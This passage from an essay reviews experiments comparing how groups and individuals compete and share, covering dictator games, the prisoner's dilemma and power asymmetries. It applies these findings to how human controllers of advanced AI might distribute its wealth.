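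In Pinter and colleagues' second experiment, leaders who were highly prone to guilt and did not have to answer to their group were less competitive than accountable leaders, and did not differ significantly from individuals. Their sense of guilt seems to have led them to treat the other side better when they did not have to meet the group's expectations. This is some of the better experimental evidence for trusting a single unaccountable ruler, but it applies only to a ruler with a strong sense of guilt. Nobody has shown that the people likely to gain sole control of advanced AI would have one, and people without one may be more likely to win a struggle for power.

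### A partner in the decision

Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2022), in *Shifting normative beliefs*, found that sharing the benefits with a partner doesn't excuse harm unless the partner also takes part in the decision. Their experiment, which they had described in an earlier version, *Partners in Crime* (2017), involved 197 students in Spain, some of whom were senders and some receivers. A receiver picked one of ten options without knowing what each option paid, relying on a message from a sender. One message identified an option that gave everyone €10. The other led to an option that gave the receiver €3 and the sender up to €17. The researchers varied the sender's payment to find out how much more than €10 each sender needed before sending the harmful message.

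Some senders decided alone. Others had a partner they could not communicate with, and the harmful message was sent only if both chose it. On average, senders with a partner were willing to send it for €1.40 less, a large difference given that the average sender in the experiment wanted about €3.28. The difference was almost the same whether the harmful message was a lie or an unwelcome truth.

Senders who had a partner considered the harmful message more acceptable and felt less guilty about sending it. More surprisingly, the receivers, who stood to lose from it, also considered it more acceptable when two people had made the decision, though they did not expect to receive it more often.

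A simpler explanation is that the payoffs differed. When a lone sender took €14, the receiver got €3, so their total was €17 instead of a possible €20. With two senders, the total was €30 whichever message they sent, so the harmful message was less wasteful. It also benefited two people at the expense of one. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a version in which the partner received the same money but had no say. Senders then behaved much as they did when they were alone, which rules out the simpler explanation. This result is also the best evidence against the idea that people excuse selfishness as loyalty, because a sender could still have claimed to be helping the partner. However, the partners were strangers, and people may feel more loyalty to colleagues they know.

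One detail of the procedure could have exaggerated the effect. A lone sender always had to write the message by hand and carry it to the receiver's desk, but when there were two senders, only one had to. Some people may have been more willing to send the harmful message because somebody else would deliver it.

People became less scrupulous even though each of them had a veto. Members of many groups can say that the others would have gone ahead anyway, but here either sender could have stopped the harmful message. A rule that every director must agree might therefore fail to make each director feel fully responsible. It could still protect outsiders, because every director would have to be willing to do harm. If having a partner raised the share of people willing to do harm from 50% to 65%, two people chosen at random would both be willing 42% of the time, compared with 50% for one person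 deciding alone.

### Do groups just reason better?

Many economists offer a less psychological explanation. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups usually make choices close to what standard game theory predicts, while individuals are more influenced by biases, limited reasoning ability and concern for others. A self-interested player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma should compete. On this view, groups compete more because they are more likely to notice this and act on it.

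A group can be better than an individual at problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to recognise, because once one member finds and explains the answer, the others accept it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a member who sees that competing gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does can prove it in a few seconds. A member who wants to cooperate has to appeal to fairness or trust, which nobody can prove. This could explain why a lone member who favoured competing was so persuasive in Morgan and Tindale's study, even if no norm of favouring one's own side was involved.

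Groups seem to reason better in some games where generosity is not an issue. In one of them, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If people picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice would be about 33. But if everyone worked this out and picked 33, the best choice would be 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to zero. Kugler and colleagues report that groups did no better than individuals in the first round, but moved towards zero faster in later rounds and earned more when they played against individuals. But in some auctions, groups were more likely than individuals to pay more for a prize than it was worth, as if they had become too eager to win.

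The main problem for this account is that people compete more in groups even when they can't reason together. In the 2015 experiment, no one discussed the choice with her own side before making it, and the researchers had already corrected any misunderstandings about the payoffs. Expecting a discussion still raised competition from 26% to 50%. The expectation may have made the women think harder, but then it should have made individuals more competitive too.

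The groups in the classic experiments also may not have served their own interests well. Those experiments lasted several rounds, so the losses from mutual competition added up. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side's average payoff is 60 points minus 20 times the share of choices that are competitive. At the average American rates of 51% for groups and 15% for individuals, groups would earn about 50 points a round and individuals 57. In any single round, each group was right to compete given how the other was behaving, as a defender of the economists could point out. But individuals avoided mutual competition by trusting each other.

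The Slovak experiments on paying to destroy other people's money provide a clearer test. Better reasoning can't explain why Bauer and colleagues found students more destructive when hidden in a group, though it could explain why so few groups were destructive after a discussion. The economists' account may therefore describe how discussion affects sensible adults, but not how membership affects people who never discuss anything. It also doesn't fit the adolescents, whose groups talked and were still more destructive than individuals.

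*Individual-Group Discontinuity from the Differing Perspectives of Campbell's Realistic Group Conflict Theory* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 1992) separated the wish to do well from the wish to win by adding a third option to the payoff table. One competitive option earned a player the most money, and the other put the player further ahead of the opponent but earned less. Groups chose both more often than individuals did. In a second experiment, groups began to sacrifice money to get ahead only after they had some experience of competition. At first, losing money put people off, and they seemed to find the option too confrontational. Simply dividing people into two categories was not enough to make them choose it. This suggests that a group's history of competition matters, so a company or government that had just won a long race for advanced AI might care more about staying ahead than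 a group that had never had a rival.

However, groups do not always compete more than individuals. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* (Wolf, Insko and colleagues, 2008) found that groups were no more competitive than individuals in two games where both sides could do well by taking turns. In Chicken, groups did compete more, but this difference disappeared when the researchers made mutual competition very harmful to both sides. Wolf and colleagues compare this to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers won't attack each other if both would be ruined. The groups held back because competing could hurt them too much, so this kind of restraint works only against an opponent who can inflict that harm.

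## Do groups give less than individuals when the recipient cannot respond?

The dictator game, in which the recipient has no say, is the closest laboratory parallel to a secure controller deciding how much AI wealth to share. Groups gave slightly more than individuals in one well-known experiment, much less in another, and about the same in several others. These results are easier to reconcile if a group does roughly what its middle member wants, because such a group will be less generous than individuals in some circumstances but not in others.

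### Two experiments with opposite results

The main evidence that groups might be more generous comes from *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game* (Cason and Mui, 1997). Participants twice decided how much money to give away, once alone and once with a partner, with $5 at stake per person each time. Individuals gave away 26.1% on average, and pairs gave away 27.6%. The difference is only about 8 cents per person, so the more interesting result is that the pairs' choices tended to follow the more generous partner.

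Cason and Mui explain this with social comparison theory, which holds that people in a group adjust their behaviour to what they think the others approve of. If people admire generosity, a member who would happily keep everything may be too embarrassed to suggest it. People who expect a committee to restrain its members have roughly this in mind.

Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2007), in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*, checked the result with students at the University of Innsbruck. In the main part of their experiment, 90 students made three decisions, each time with €5. First, each decided alone how much to give to a recipient. Then they formed teams of three and had ten minutes in an anonymous online chat to agree on how much each of them would give to a member of another team. Finally, each decided alone again. The recipients were different every time, and nobody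 knew what the next stage would involve.

Another 20 students made all three decisions alone. They served as a control group, in case people simply become less generous with repetition.

| Average gift out of €5 | First decision | Second decision | Third decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group (alone, in a team, alone) | €0.94 | €0.54 | €0.66 |
| Control group (always alone) | €1.27 | €1.17 | €1.25 |

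The teams gave 43% less than the same people had given alone, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The most generous team gave €1.50 per member, whereas one individual had given the full €5.

The comparison with the control group is less convincing. At the second decision, teams gave €0.54 and individuals €1.17, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The control group had also given 33 cents more at the first decision, probably by chance, so comparing only the second decisions exaggerates the effect of deciding in a team. Subtracting the control group's 10-cent fall from the main group's 40-cent fall gives a fairer estimate of 30 cents, or 6% of the stake. Deciding in teams probably made these students less generous, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the control group had only 20 people.

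Teams and individuals differed less in the proportion who gave nothing than in the average gift. Twelve of the 30 teams (40%) gave nothing, compared with 34% of the individuals at their first decision. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. For AI wealth, this proportion might matter more than the average, because even a small share of a very large fortune could make outsiders rich.

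### How the teams justified giving less

Luhan and colleagues recorded the teams' chats, which averaged about 22 messages per team. In 22 of the 30 teams, somebody argued for keeping more for themselves. They talked about what would be good for the team, which fits the norm of favouring one's own side, and nobody presented the argument as plain selfishness.

Students in 17 teams appealed to fairness, but in 11 of these they used it to argue for smaller gifts. They typically argued that the recipients couldn't expect a fair share because they wouldn't have given one themselves. These teams gave €0.52 per member on average, close to the overall average of €0.54. In the other six, where someone argued that fairness required a larger gift, the average was €0.70. Two students cited their expertise in economics when they proposed giving nothing, and their teams gave nothing.

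The argument about what the recipients would have done had no bearing on the students' safety or earnings, because the recipients had no decision to make. It seems to have worked as an excuse, and a controller of advanced AI could use the same excuse against almost anyone, since nobody can prove how they would have behaved with such power.

These conversations also reveal a weakness in social comparison theory. Luhan and colleagues point out that the theory would predict smaller gifts if team members came to regard small gifts as normal. Wanting their teammates' approval can therefore make people either more or less generous, and we can't use the theory to predict which unless we already know what the teammates approve of.

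### Experiments that found no difference

Franzen and Pointner's *Giving according to preferences* (2013) used a design very similar to the Innsbruck one. Participants first played the dictator game alone, then joined groups of three and discussed a joint decision by instant messaging. This time, the groups gave neither more nor less than individuals. Members mostly proposed what they had chosen alone, and these proposals determined what the group gave.

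*How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* (Doerrenberg and Feldhaus, 2022) also found no difference between groups and individuals, and it lists *Contagion of Self-Interested Behavior* (Ito and colleagues, 2016) as another experiment with that result. Instead of deciding how much money to give, participants in the 2022 experiment decided how much to take from the recipient. Some decided alone, and others had to agree with a partner in a private chat. Some were told that the recipient was a well-known local charity for children with cancer. The others knew only that it was an association, which in Germany could be anything from a charity to a hobby club. When participants took money, the recipient lost more than the participants gained.

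Pairs did not take significantly more or less than individuals. People took considerably less from the children's charity than from the unnamed association, and the difference was about the same for pairs and individuals. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus therefore found no evidence that a deserving recipient restrains groups more than individuals. They had thought it might, since few people would want to be heard arguing for taking money from sick children.

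He and Villeval (2014), in *Are Teams Less Inequality Averse than Individuals?*, measured generosity more indirectly, with 336 volunteers in Beijing. In each of 21 choices, a dictator could either keep 400 points and leave the recipient with nothing, or have both sides receive the same amount. That amount rose from zero to 400 in steps of 20. A dictator who accepted 220 points each gave up 180 of the 400 points, or 45%, so that the recipient would get the same amount.

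Teams of three had to agree unanimously, but they couldn't talk. Each member submitted a proposal and saw the other two, and they repeated this until all three matched or ten minutes had passed. In the three versions of the experiment that included teams, individuals were willing to give up 51%, 45% and 36% of the points on average, and teams 51%, 50% and 35%. With only about 32 teams in each version, He and Villeval could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but the averages don't suggest that teams were more selfish.

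Unlike the giver in a standard dictator game, these participants could sometimes increase the total by sharing. If both sides received 220 points, the total was 440 instead of 400. This may make the experiment slightly more like sharing AI wealth, because a dollar is usually worth more to a poor recipient than to a very rich giver.

| Experiment | Size of group | How members reached a decision | Generosity compared with individuals |
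|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Mui | 2 | Talking face to face | Slightly higher |
| Luhan and colleagues | 3 | Anonymous chat | Lower |
| Franzen and Pointner | 3 | Instant messaging | No difference |
| Doerrenberg and Feldhaus | 2 | Private chat | No significant difference |
| He and Villeval | 3 | Repeated proposals without discussion | No significant difference |

### What else might affect generosity?

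The children's charity made a clear difference to how much people took, but deciding in a pair did not. As Doerrenberg and Feldhaus note, Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games also found that people give more when the recipient is clearly deserving. So what the people controlling advanced AI think of outsiders could matter more than how many of them there are.

Sharing could also depend on whether the people in control think they have earned the wealth. Dictators in laboratory experiments usually receive their money as a windfall, so they can fairly easily see that they have no better claim to it than the recipient does. The founders of an AI company might feel that they had earned all their wealth through years of work and risk. Officials who later took over the company might feel less attached to the money, although they could persuade themselves that they had earned it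 by winning power. A lone ruler who saw the wealth as a personal achievement might therefore share less than a committee that saw it as luck.

### Which member gets their way?

A group can be less generous than its members are on average, even if nobody becomes more selfish. Suppose that one person would give nothing, another 50 cents and a third €2.30. Deciding alone, they would give 93 cents on average. If the group adopted the middle member's choice, each would give 50 cents. The third person's generosity would raise the individual average without affecting the group's choice.

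*How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, by Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, provides the best evidence that something like this happens. In their experiment, one player could send up to 10 tokens to a group of five students at Harvard Business School, and the group then decided how many tokens to send back. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent in each direction. The group had a dictator's power, because by the time it decided, the other player could do nothing more to affect the result. But this wasn't a pure dictator game, because the group may have felt gratitude or obligation.

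Before each discussion, the members secretly wrote down what they wanted the group to do. They had a reason to be honest, because there was a 50% chance that the experimenters would carry out one member's private choice instead of the group's. The members then talked in a private room and could decide however they liked.

Across 156 such decisions, the middle member had a significant influence on the result. So did the members immediately on either side, but their effects roughly cancelled out. The most and least generous members had no significant influence. On average, groups sent back less than their members had wanted individually. Ambrus and colleagues attribute this mainly to the middle member being less generous than the average, as in the example above. Groups' choices also varied less than individuals' choices, because the groups usually ignored extreme views.

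This explanation fits the dictator games well. In the Innsbruck experiment, individuals gave €0.94 on average, but their median gift was €0.50, close to the €0.54 that teams gave. In Beijing, the skew went the other way. Individuals were willing to give up about 44% of the points on average, but more than half would have given up at least 50%. A team that followed its middle member would have had no reason to become more selfish, and He and Villeval found that middle members drove the teams' decisions.

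A pair has no middle member. If two people split the difference between their wishes, pairs will give the same as individuals on average, however unevenly generosity is spread. Both experiments that used pairs had results close to this. Luhan and colleagues doubted that team size explained why their result differed from Cason and Mui's, partly because groups of two and three had behaved alike in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment. But players in a prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or compete, so they can't split the difference.

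It's harder to explain why Franzen and Pointner, who also used groups of three, found no difference. One reason could be how the groups were formed. Luhan and colleagues put one student from the least generous third, one from the middle third and one from the most generous third in every team, so each team's middle member was moderately generous. Franzen and Pointner formed groups at random, so two generous people could end up together and outweigh a selfish one.

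In the example above, where a third of the population would give nothing, a third 50 cents and a third €2.30, teams formed in the Innsbruck way would always give 50 cents. Teams formed at random would give 84 cents on average if they followed their middle member, which isn't far below the individual average of 93 cents. This is only a conjecture about why the two experiments differed, but it is a reason not to treat the Innsbruck result as typical of groups.

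Luhan and colleagues concluded that the most selfish member had the strongest influence on the team's gift. In their statistical analysis, the gift rose with the amount the team's least generous member had given when alone, while the other two members' earlier gifts had no significant effect. This result is rather fragile. About a third of the students had given nothing on their own, and each team's least generous member came from the bottom third, so most of these members had probably given nothing. The estimate of their influence must then depend on the few who had given something. Together, all three members' earlier gifts explained only 8% of the variation between teams.

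The most selfish members may have had some extra influence, though. In an earlier version of their paper, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009) report that groups that voted without discussion followed the middle member's choice. When groups had a discussion, the member one step more selfish than the middle member also had influence. In a group of three, that is the most selfish member. This fits Morgan and Tindale's finding, described earlier, that a lone competitor was more persuasive than a lone cooperator.

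The most selfish members in Innsbruck wrote 34% of the words, almost exactly their share of the team, so talking more does not explain how they got their way. They made 56% of the arguments that fairness justified a smaller gift, but there were so few of these arguments that the difference could be due to chance.

The aggregation rule (how members' separate wishes become one decision) might matter too. The Innsbruck teams had to submit a unanimous answer but could choose how to reach it. The seven teams that overruled a member or had to win one over gave only about €0.14 per member. The 22 other teams that the researchers classified, which agreed at once or compromised, gave about €0.63. The researchers found no significant differences between the types of decision, and seven teams are too few to justify a conclusion. But a larger experiment would be useful, because a controller's founding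 rules could require either a majority or a compromise.

### Choosing for yourself and choosing for others

When a committee decides, its members have to combine their different wishes, and each member is also choosing for other people. In one session of their experiment, Ambrus and colleagues separated these two effects by asking participants what they would choose if their decision affected only their own earnings. Participants sent back less when they chose for the whole group than when they chose only for themselves, and the amount fell again by about as much when the group combined its members' wishes.

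The evidence comes from only one of the seven sessions, but it bears directly on whether a single ruler would share more. A president who decides alone is still choosing for a country, and a chief executive may be choosing for shareholders. Either might be less generous than with their own money, as a committee would be. Someone who personally owned the AI and its profits would be closer to the individuals in these experiments.

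He and Villeval found a change in the opposite direction. In their experiment, members often opened the bargaining with proposals more generous than the choices they made alone. They did much the same whether or not their teammates could see who had made each proposal, so a wish to look good seems a less likely explanation. He and Villeval think it more likely that generous members expected selfish colleagues and proposed giving more than they wanted to, so that the final compromise would be close to their real preference.

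The women in the Southampton experiment described earlier also seem to have expected their colleagues to be selfish, but they responded by competing more. One difference is that they would have had to defend a finished decision, while the Beijing students could still influence their colleagues. A committee might therefore be more generous if members stated their proposals before hearing what others wanted, and then negotiated.

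### Face-to-face discussion

Cason and Mui called each pair to the front of the room, where the other participants could see who was working with whom, and then sent the partners into a hallway to talk face to face. In Innsbruck, team members were anonymous and communicated only by computer. Luhan and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why their teams were more selfish.

They cite Bohnet and Frey, who found that dictators gave more when participants could identify one another, even though their decisions stayed secret. They also cite Kocher and Sutter, who found that teams making the first move in a gift-exchange game were more selfish when they voted electronically on proposals than when they talked in person. People may find it easier to propose something selfish electronically than face to face.

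But anonymity can't be the whole explanation. The groups in two of the experiments that found no difference also communicated by computer. Participants in Beijing behaved similarly whether their proposals were anonymous or not, though they never had to defend them aloud. Face-to-face discussion doesn't guarantee generosity either. The Harvard groups met in person and still gave back less than their members had wanted on average.

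In this respect, a real board or cabinet is more like Cason and Mui's pairs. Its members know each other and usually meet in person, and outsiders often know who they are. If the experiments using anonymous chats exaggerate how selfish groups are, a board might be more generous than the Innsbruck teams were. However, its members would have had far longer to become loyal to each other, and none of these experiments tested the effect of that loyalty.

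### Giving money or taking it

In most dictator games, the dictator starts with the money and can keep all of it by doing nothing. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus's participants had to take it from someone else. This may have made pairs and individuals behave more alike, because a pair member who wanted more money had to propose taking it from the recipient. But Doerrenberg and Feldhaus did not compare taking with giving, so this is a guess.

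Generosity may also depend on whether dictators can take money from the recipient as well as give it. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes a 2014 re-analysis of Engel's data by Zhang and Ortmann. They confirmed most of Engel's results but found a substantial effect of allowing taking, where Engel had found no significant effect.

It isn't obvious who owns AI wealth to begin with. A company that regards the profits as its own will think of sharing as a gift, but if a law or treaty has already promised everyone a share, keeping the money means taking it from them. Many people are more reluctant to take what belongs to others than to withhold a gift, so outsiders might do better if they had a claim to some of the wealth before anyone gained secure control. Such a claim would help only if whoever gained control still respected it, but a selfish member of the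 group would at least have to propose taking outsiders' money rather than just not giving them any.

### What members do after the group has decided

A group member who is overruled can sometimes make up for the group's decision afterwards. At the end of Doerrenberg and Feldhaus's experiment, every participant could donate part of their own participation fee to the same recipient. Those who had decided in pairs donated significantly more than those who had decided alone. Among pair members, those who had wanted to take less than the pair's final amount donated more than twice as much as all the others, and almost six times as much as those who had wanted to take more.

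Doerrenberg and Feldhaus think that these people were making amends. Part of the difference must have a simpler cause, since people who want to take less from a charity are presumably also keener to donate to it. But this can't explain why people in pairs donated more overall, because the researchers assigned participants to pairs at random.

By contrast, when a team of Innsbruck students had given less than one of its members had given alone, that member nearly always gave less at the next individual decision. By the third decision, students who had been in teams gave €0.66 on average, compared with €1.25 in the control group. The Harvard students also moved towards their previous group's choice, especially those whose views had been extreme.

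The difference may depend on who received the money. The participants in Doerrenberg and Feldhaus's experiment could repay the recipient they had taken from, while the Innsbruck students faced a new stranger they owed nothing. A member of a real committee would probably face both situations. After a stingy decision, a wealthy director could donate some of their own money to the people who had lost out. But a committee that controlled AI wealth would make many such decisions, and a generous director who kept losing the argument might eventually come to agree with the others.

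## Does having power over the other side change the comparison?

In the standard prisoner's dilemma both sides have equal power, and in the dictator game one side has all of it. A group that controlled advanced AI might spend years in between, far stronger than everyone else but still vulnerable to them. In the newest experiment on unequal power, individuals in the stronger position competed almost as much as groups did. In an older experiment, where the weaker side could do nothing to the stronger, groups were still more competitive than individuals.

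### Measuring power from a payoff table

John Thibaut and Harold Kelley worked out how to measure power from a payoff table. Fate control is one side's power to change the other side's payoff by its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, B gets 60 or 80 points if A cooperates, an average of 70, and 20 or 40 if A competes, an average of 30. A's fate control over B is the difference between these averages, 40 points. B has the same fate control over A because the table is symmetrical.

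Each side also has some control over its own payoff, which psychologists call reflexive control. A gets 60 or 20 by cooperating, an average of 40, and 80 or 40 by competing, an average of 60, so the difference is 20. Whatever B does, A gives up 20 points by cooperating and B receives 40 more.

A company whose AI made its owners rich would have a lot of control over its own payoff. If the public also depended on it for their income, it would have a lot of fate control too. A dictator in the laboratory game has both, so the game can't show whether one kind of power makes people more selfish than the other. Wildschut and Insko thought fate control might be worse. They cite a study by Cislak and colleagues, in which people with influence over others at work were more willing to exploit people, while those who felt in control of their own lives were less willing.

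### Making the table unequal

To separate the two kinds of power, Wildschut and Insko made two unequal tables. In one of them, A kept a fate control of 40 but B's fell to 20, and each side could still change its own payoff by 20. If each side's payoffs average 50 points, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, the table looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A earns 50, B earns 60 | A earns 30, B earns 80 |
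| A competes | A earns 70, B earns 20 | A earns 50, B earns 40 |

A is stronger only because B can now do half as much to help or harm A. A's effect on B hasn't changed. When A cooperates, A still loses 20 points and B gains 40. The people who control AI might become powerful in a similar way, by no longer needing workers or taxpayers.

With the new numbers, A also no longer has a selfish reason to want an understanding with B. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides get more from mutual cooperation (60 points) than from mutual competition (40), but here A gets 50 either way.

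In the other unequal table, both sides had a fate control of 40, but A could raise its own payoff by 40 by competing, while B could raise its own by only 20. Again A gained nothing from mutual cooperation, because the 40 points it gave up by cooperating cancelled the 40 it received from B's cooperation.

### What people did with more power

Wildschut and Insko randomly assigned 398 students to ten conditions. Each student acted either as an individual or as a member of one of the supposed groups described earlier. Students had either the same power as the other side, or more or less of one of the two kinds of power than the other side. They played one round and could not communicate with anyone.

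| Share choosing to compete | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 43% | 69% |
| Less control over the other side | 65% | 68% |
| More control over the other side | 84% | 87% |
| Less control over own payoff | 54% | 74% |
| More control over own payoff | 74% | 75% |
| All conditions | 63% | 74% |

Groups competed more than individuals overall, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Power had a clearer effect. People competed 73% of the time when power was unequal and 57% when it was equal, and the stronger side was responsible for the increase. Strong players competed 80% of the time. Weak players competed 65% of the time, which was not significantly more than players with equal power. The kind of power the strong players had made no significant difference.

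The most striking change is among individuals, who competed 43% of the time against an equal and 84% of the time when they had more control over the other side. In both cases, cooperating would have lost them 20 points and given the other person 40. They seem to have become much less willing to make that sacrifice when the other person mattered less to them.

### Did power shrink the gap between groups and individuals?

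The gap between groups and individuals was 26 points when the two sides had equal power. It averaged 7 points across the four unequal positions and only 2 points across the two strong ones.

Wildschut and Insko nevertheless conclude that the discontinuity effect holds at every level of power. They tested whether the size of the gap depended on power and found no significant interaction (p = 0.45). A narrower test comparing equal power with all the unequal positions was not significant either (p = 0.15). They accept that they could have missed a small interaction, but point out that only one of the 48 experiments in the 2003 meta-analysis had a larger sample, and that they found no sign of a shrinking gap in the participants' expectations and motives.

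That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show that strong groups behave worse than strong individuals. Each condition had only about 40 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap among strong players runs from roughly −10 to +14 points. The true gap could be zero or as large as the 11 points found in the experiment as a whole.

Perhaps the gap was small because powerful individuals were already so competitive. If 84% of them compete, groups can't exceed them by more than 16 points. Comparing odds instead of percentages partly allows for this limit. With equal power, the odds of competing were about three times as high in groups as among individuals. If power had left that ratio unchanged, the two kinds of powerful group would have competed about 94% and 89% of the time. They actually competed 87% and 75% of the time, so the limit explains some of the narrowing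 of the gap but probably not all. It also can't explain why groups and individuals with less control over the other side were so similar, at 68% and 65%.

The participants' motives are still a reason not to dismiss the group effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, strong groups rated their wish to earn more than the other side about 0.9 points higher than strong individuals did. The difference was almost the same when the two sides had equal power. A decision about how much money to give away might reflect the strength of this wish, which a choice between two options can't measure.

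The result about individuals is the less reassuring one when applied to a controller of advanced AI. The individuals who cooperated in the classic experiments were dealing with their equals. A single ruler wouldn't be, so we shouldn't expect the ruler to cooperate as readily as they did.

### The wish to come out ahead

Wildschut and Insko asked about five reasons for choosing, and only the wish for relative gain followed the same pattern as competition. It was stronger in groups than among individuals, with unequal power than with equal power, and among strong players than among weak ones.

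They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, in this case the wish to win. It multiplies the change in that wish between conditions by the extra competition that goes with a stronger wish. The wish to win accounts for the equivalent of about 11 percentage points between groups and individuals, which is the whole overall gap. It accounts for only about 5 of the 16 points between unequal and equal power, and about 4 of the 15 points between strong and weak players. Most of the effect of power must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the fact that the strong side had nothing to gain from mutual cooperation.

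These estimates are correlational because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and levels of power but could not randomly assign a wish to win. They also asked about motives after the choice, so people who had just competed may have inferred that they wanted to win. Another feeling, such as dislike of the other side, could have increased both the wish to win and the competition. The wish to earn as much as possible was also more strongly correlated with competing (0.51) than the wish to win was (0.43). A better test would change the motive directly, for example by hiding the other side's earnings, and measure whether groups became less competitive.

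Some evidence comes from experiments in which getting ahead costs money. In *Anti-Social Behavior in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlikova and colleagues report that among the Slovak and Ugandan adolescents mentioned earlier, those deciding in groups more often reduced everyone's payoff in a way that improved their own side's relative position. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so being in a group caused the difference, but the choice could have come from malice rather than a desire to get ahead.

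Henri Tajfel's experiments in the early 1970s are an older example. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* recounts how Tajfel and his colleagues randomly divided twelve-year-old boys into groups and had them privately allocate money to members of their own group and the other one. The boys showed some fairness, but they also accepted less for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other. Insko and colleagues' experiment with a third option found that dividing people into categories was not enough to produce this behaviour. One difference is that Tajfel's boys were allocating money to other people, so they may have found it easier to give some up.

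### When the weaker side can do nothing

The strong players in the 2025 experiment could still lose 20 or 40 points if the other side competed, so they had some reason for fear. The groups with the most control over the other side reported more distrust than players in any other condition, an average of 4.22 out of 7. Their power had not made them feel safe, or at least had not made them think better of their opponents.

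Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1991), in *The Generality of the Individual-Group Discontinuity Effect*, removed any danger to the strong side. It earned 42 points by competing and 33 by cooperating, whatever the weak side did. The weak side averaged 52.5 points if the strong side cooperated and 22.5 if it competed, so the strong side had a fate control of 30 and the weak side had none.

The researchers used pairs of individuals and pairs of three-person groups, and compared the strong side's choices with choices in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Groups competed more than individuals, and people with one-sided power competed more than people with equal power. As in the later experiment, there was no significant interaction between being in a group and having one-sided power.

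When the strong side "competes", it keeps 9 points that would have been worth 30 to somebody else. Calling this competitive is odd, because there is no contest to win or lose. The choice is very close to a dictator game in which every dollar given away more than triples. Distrust can't justify keeping the points, so the result suggests that groups can be less generous than individuals even when they are perfectly safe.

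Wildschut and Insko criticise the experiment because it analysed only the strong side, and because few real relationships are so one-sided. Neither objection matters much here, since the question is how the strong behave, and a secure AI controller could have one of those rare one-sided relationships with outsiders. It is more worrying that the results also depended on an unexpected combination of the participants' gender, the type of table and the order of the items. The experiment would be worth repeating with a large sample, especially as most of the dictator games described earlier showed no difference between groups and individuals.

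### A group that could take what it wanted

In a 1983 experiment summarised by Wildschut and Insko, Insko and colleagues gave one group the power to confiscate. Each of the three groups had four people and folded a different kind of origami figure. The groups could keep or trade their figures, and at the end they exchanged them for money. Everyone could earn more if the groups folded more figures and distributed them well.

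One group's figures were more valuable and easier to make, and it could take the others' figures without bargaining for them. It could then keep what it took or share it out again. This group earned more than the others and treated them with what the researchers called "remarkable callousness".

The situation is closer to controlling advanced AI than a payoff table is, because the powerful group had the most productive work and could seize everyone else's. But the group's higher earnings are weak evidence of greed, since a group with better products would probably have earned more than the others even by trading honestly. Wildschut and Insko also describe no comparison with individuals, so we can't tell whether one person with the same power would have been kinder.

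The effect of power may depend on who holds it. Wildschut and Insko cite research by Howard, Gardner and Thompson that compared people who think of themselves as closely connected to others with people who see themselves as independent. Those who felt connected used power more kindly than the others in negotiations between individuals, but more exploitatively than the others in negotiations between groups. Someone like this might treat outsiders generously when ruling alone but ruthlessly when ruling as part of a committee.

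### Can the weaker side restrain the stronger?

The 2025 experiment had only one round, so nobody could punish a strong player who took advantage of them. Wildschut and Insko think that repeated dealings could restrain the strong, because even a weak side can use what power it has to make exploitation less worthwhile.

Research on individuals gives mixed support for this. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had strong and weak players play each other repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma with an option to punish. Players who had been competing were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to keep competing and to retaliate.

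Repeated interaction can also help the stronger side. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that people readily adopted extortionate strategies once some had more power than others. An extortionist cooperates just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the other person, and takes most of the gains. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, used mathematical models and simulations and concluded that unequal power makes cooperation based on returning favours harder to sustain.

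An extortionist still needs something from the other person, and so has to leave them a little. A controller whose AI did all the work might need nothing from outsiders, who then could not restrain it by refusing to cooperate.

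## When do groups cooperate as much as individuals, or more?

Groups cooperate much more when they expect to benefit from it. In a prisoner's dilemma with many rounds, teams of two cooperated less than individuals at first, but more with practice. Groups of three cooperated more when they expected to meet the other side again, or when the other side could reciprocate. When people could help their own group without hurting another, hardly anyone chose to hurt the other group. This is fairly good news about rivals developing advanced AI, who can still reward and punish each other, but it is less encouraging for people who have nothing to offer.

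### Learning to cooperate

Cooper and Kagel (2022), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared 104 students playing alone with 58 teams of two. Each side got 105 points if both cooperated and 75 if both competed. If only one side competed, it got 175 and the other got 5. After every round there was a 90% chance of another round with the same opponent, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. After each match, everyone faced a new opponent, and most sessions had at least nine matches. Teammates stayed together throughout and talked in a private chat, but the two sides could not communicate. Each teammate received the team's full payoff, so the stakes per person were the same as for individuals.

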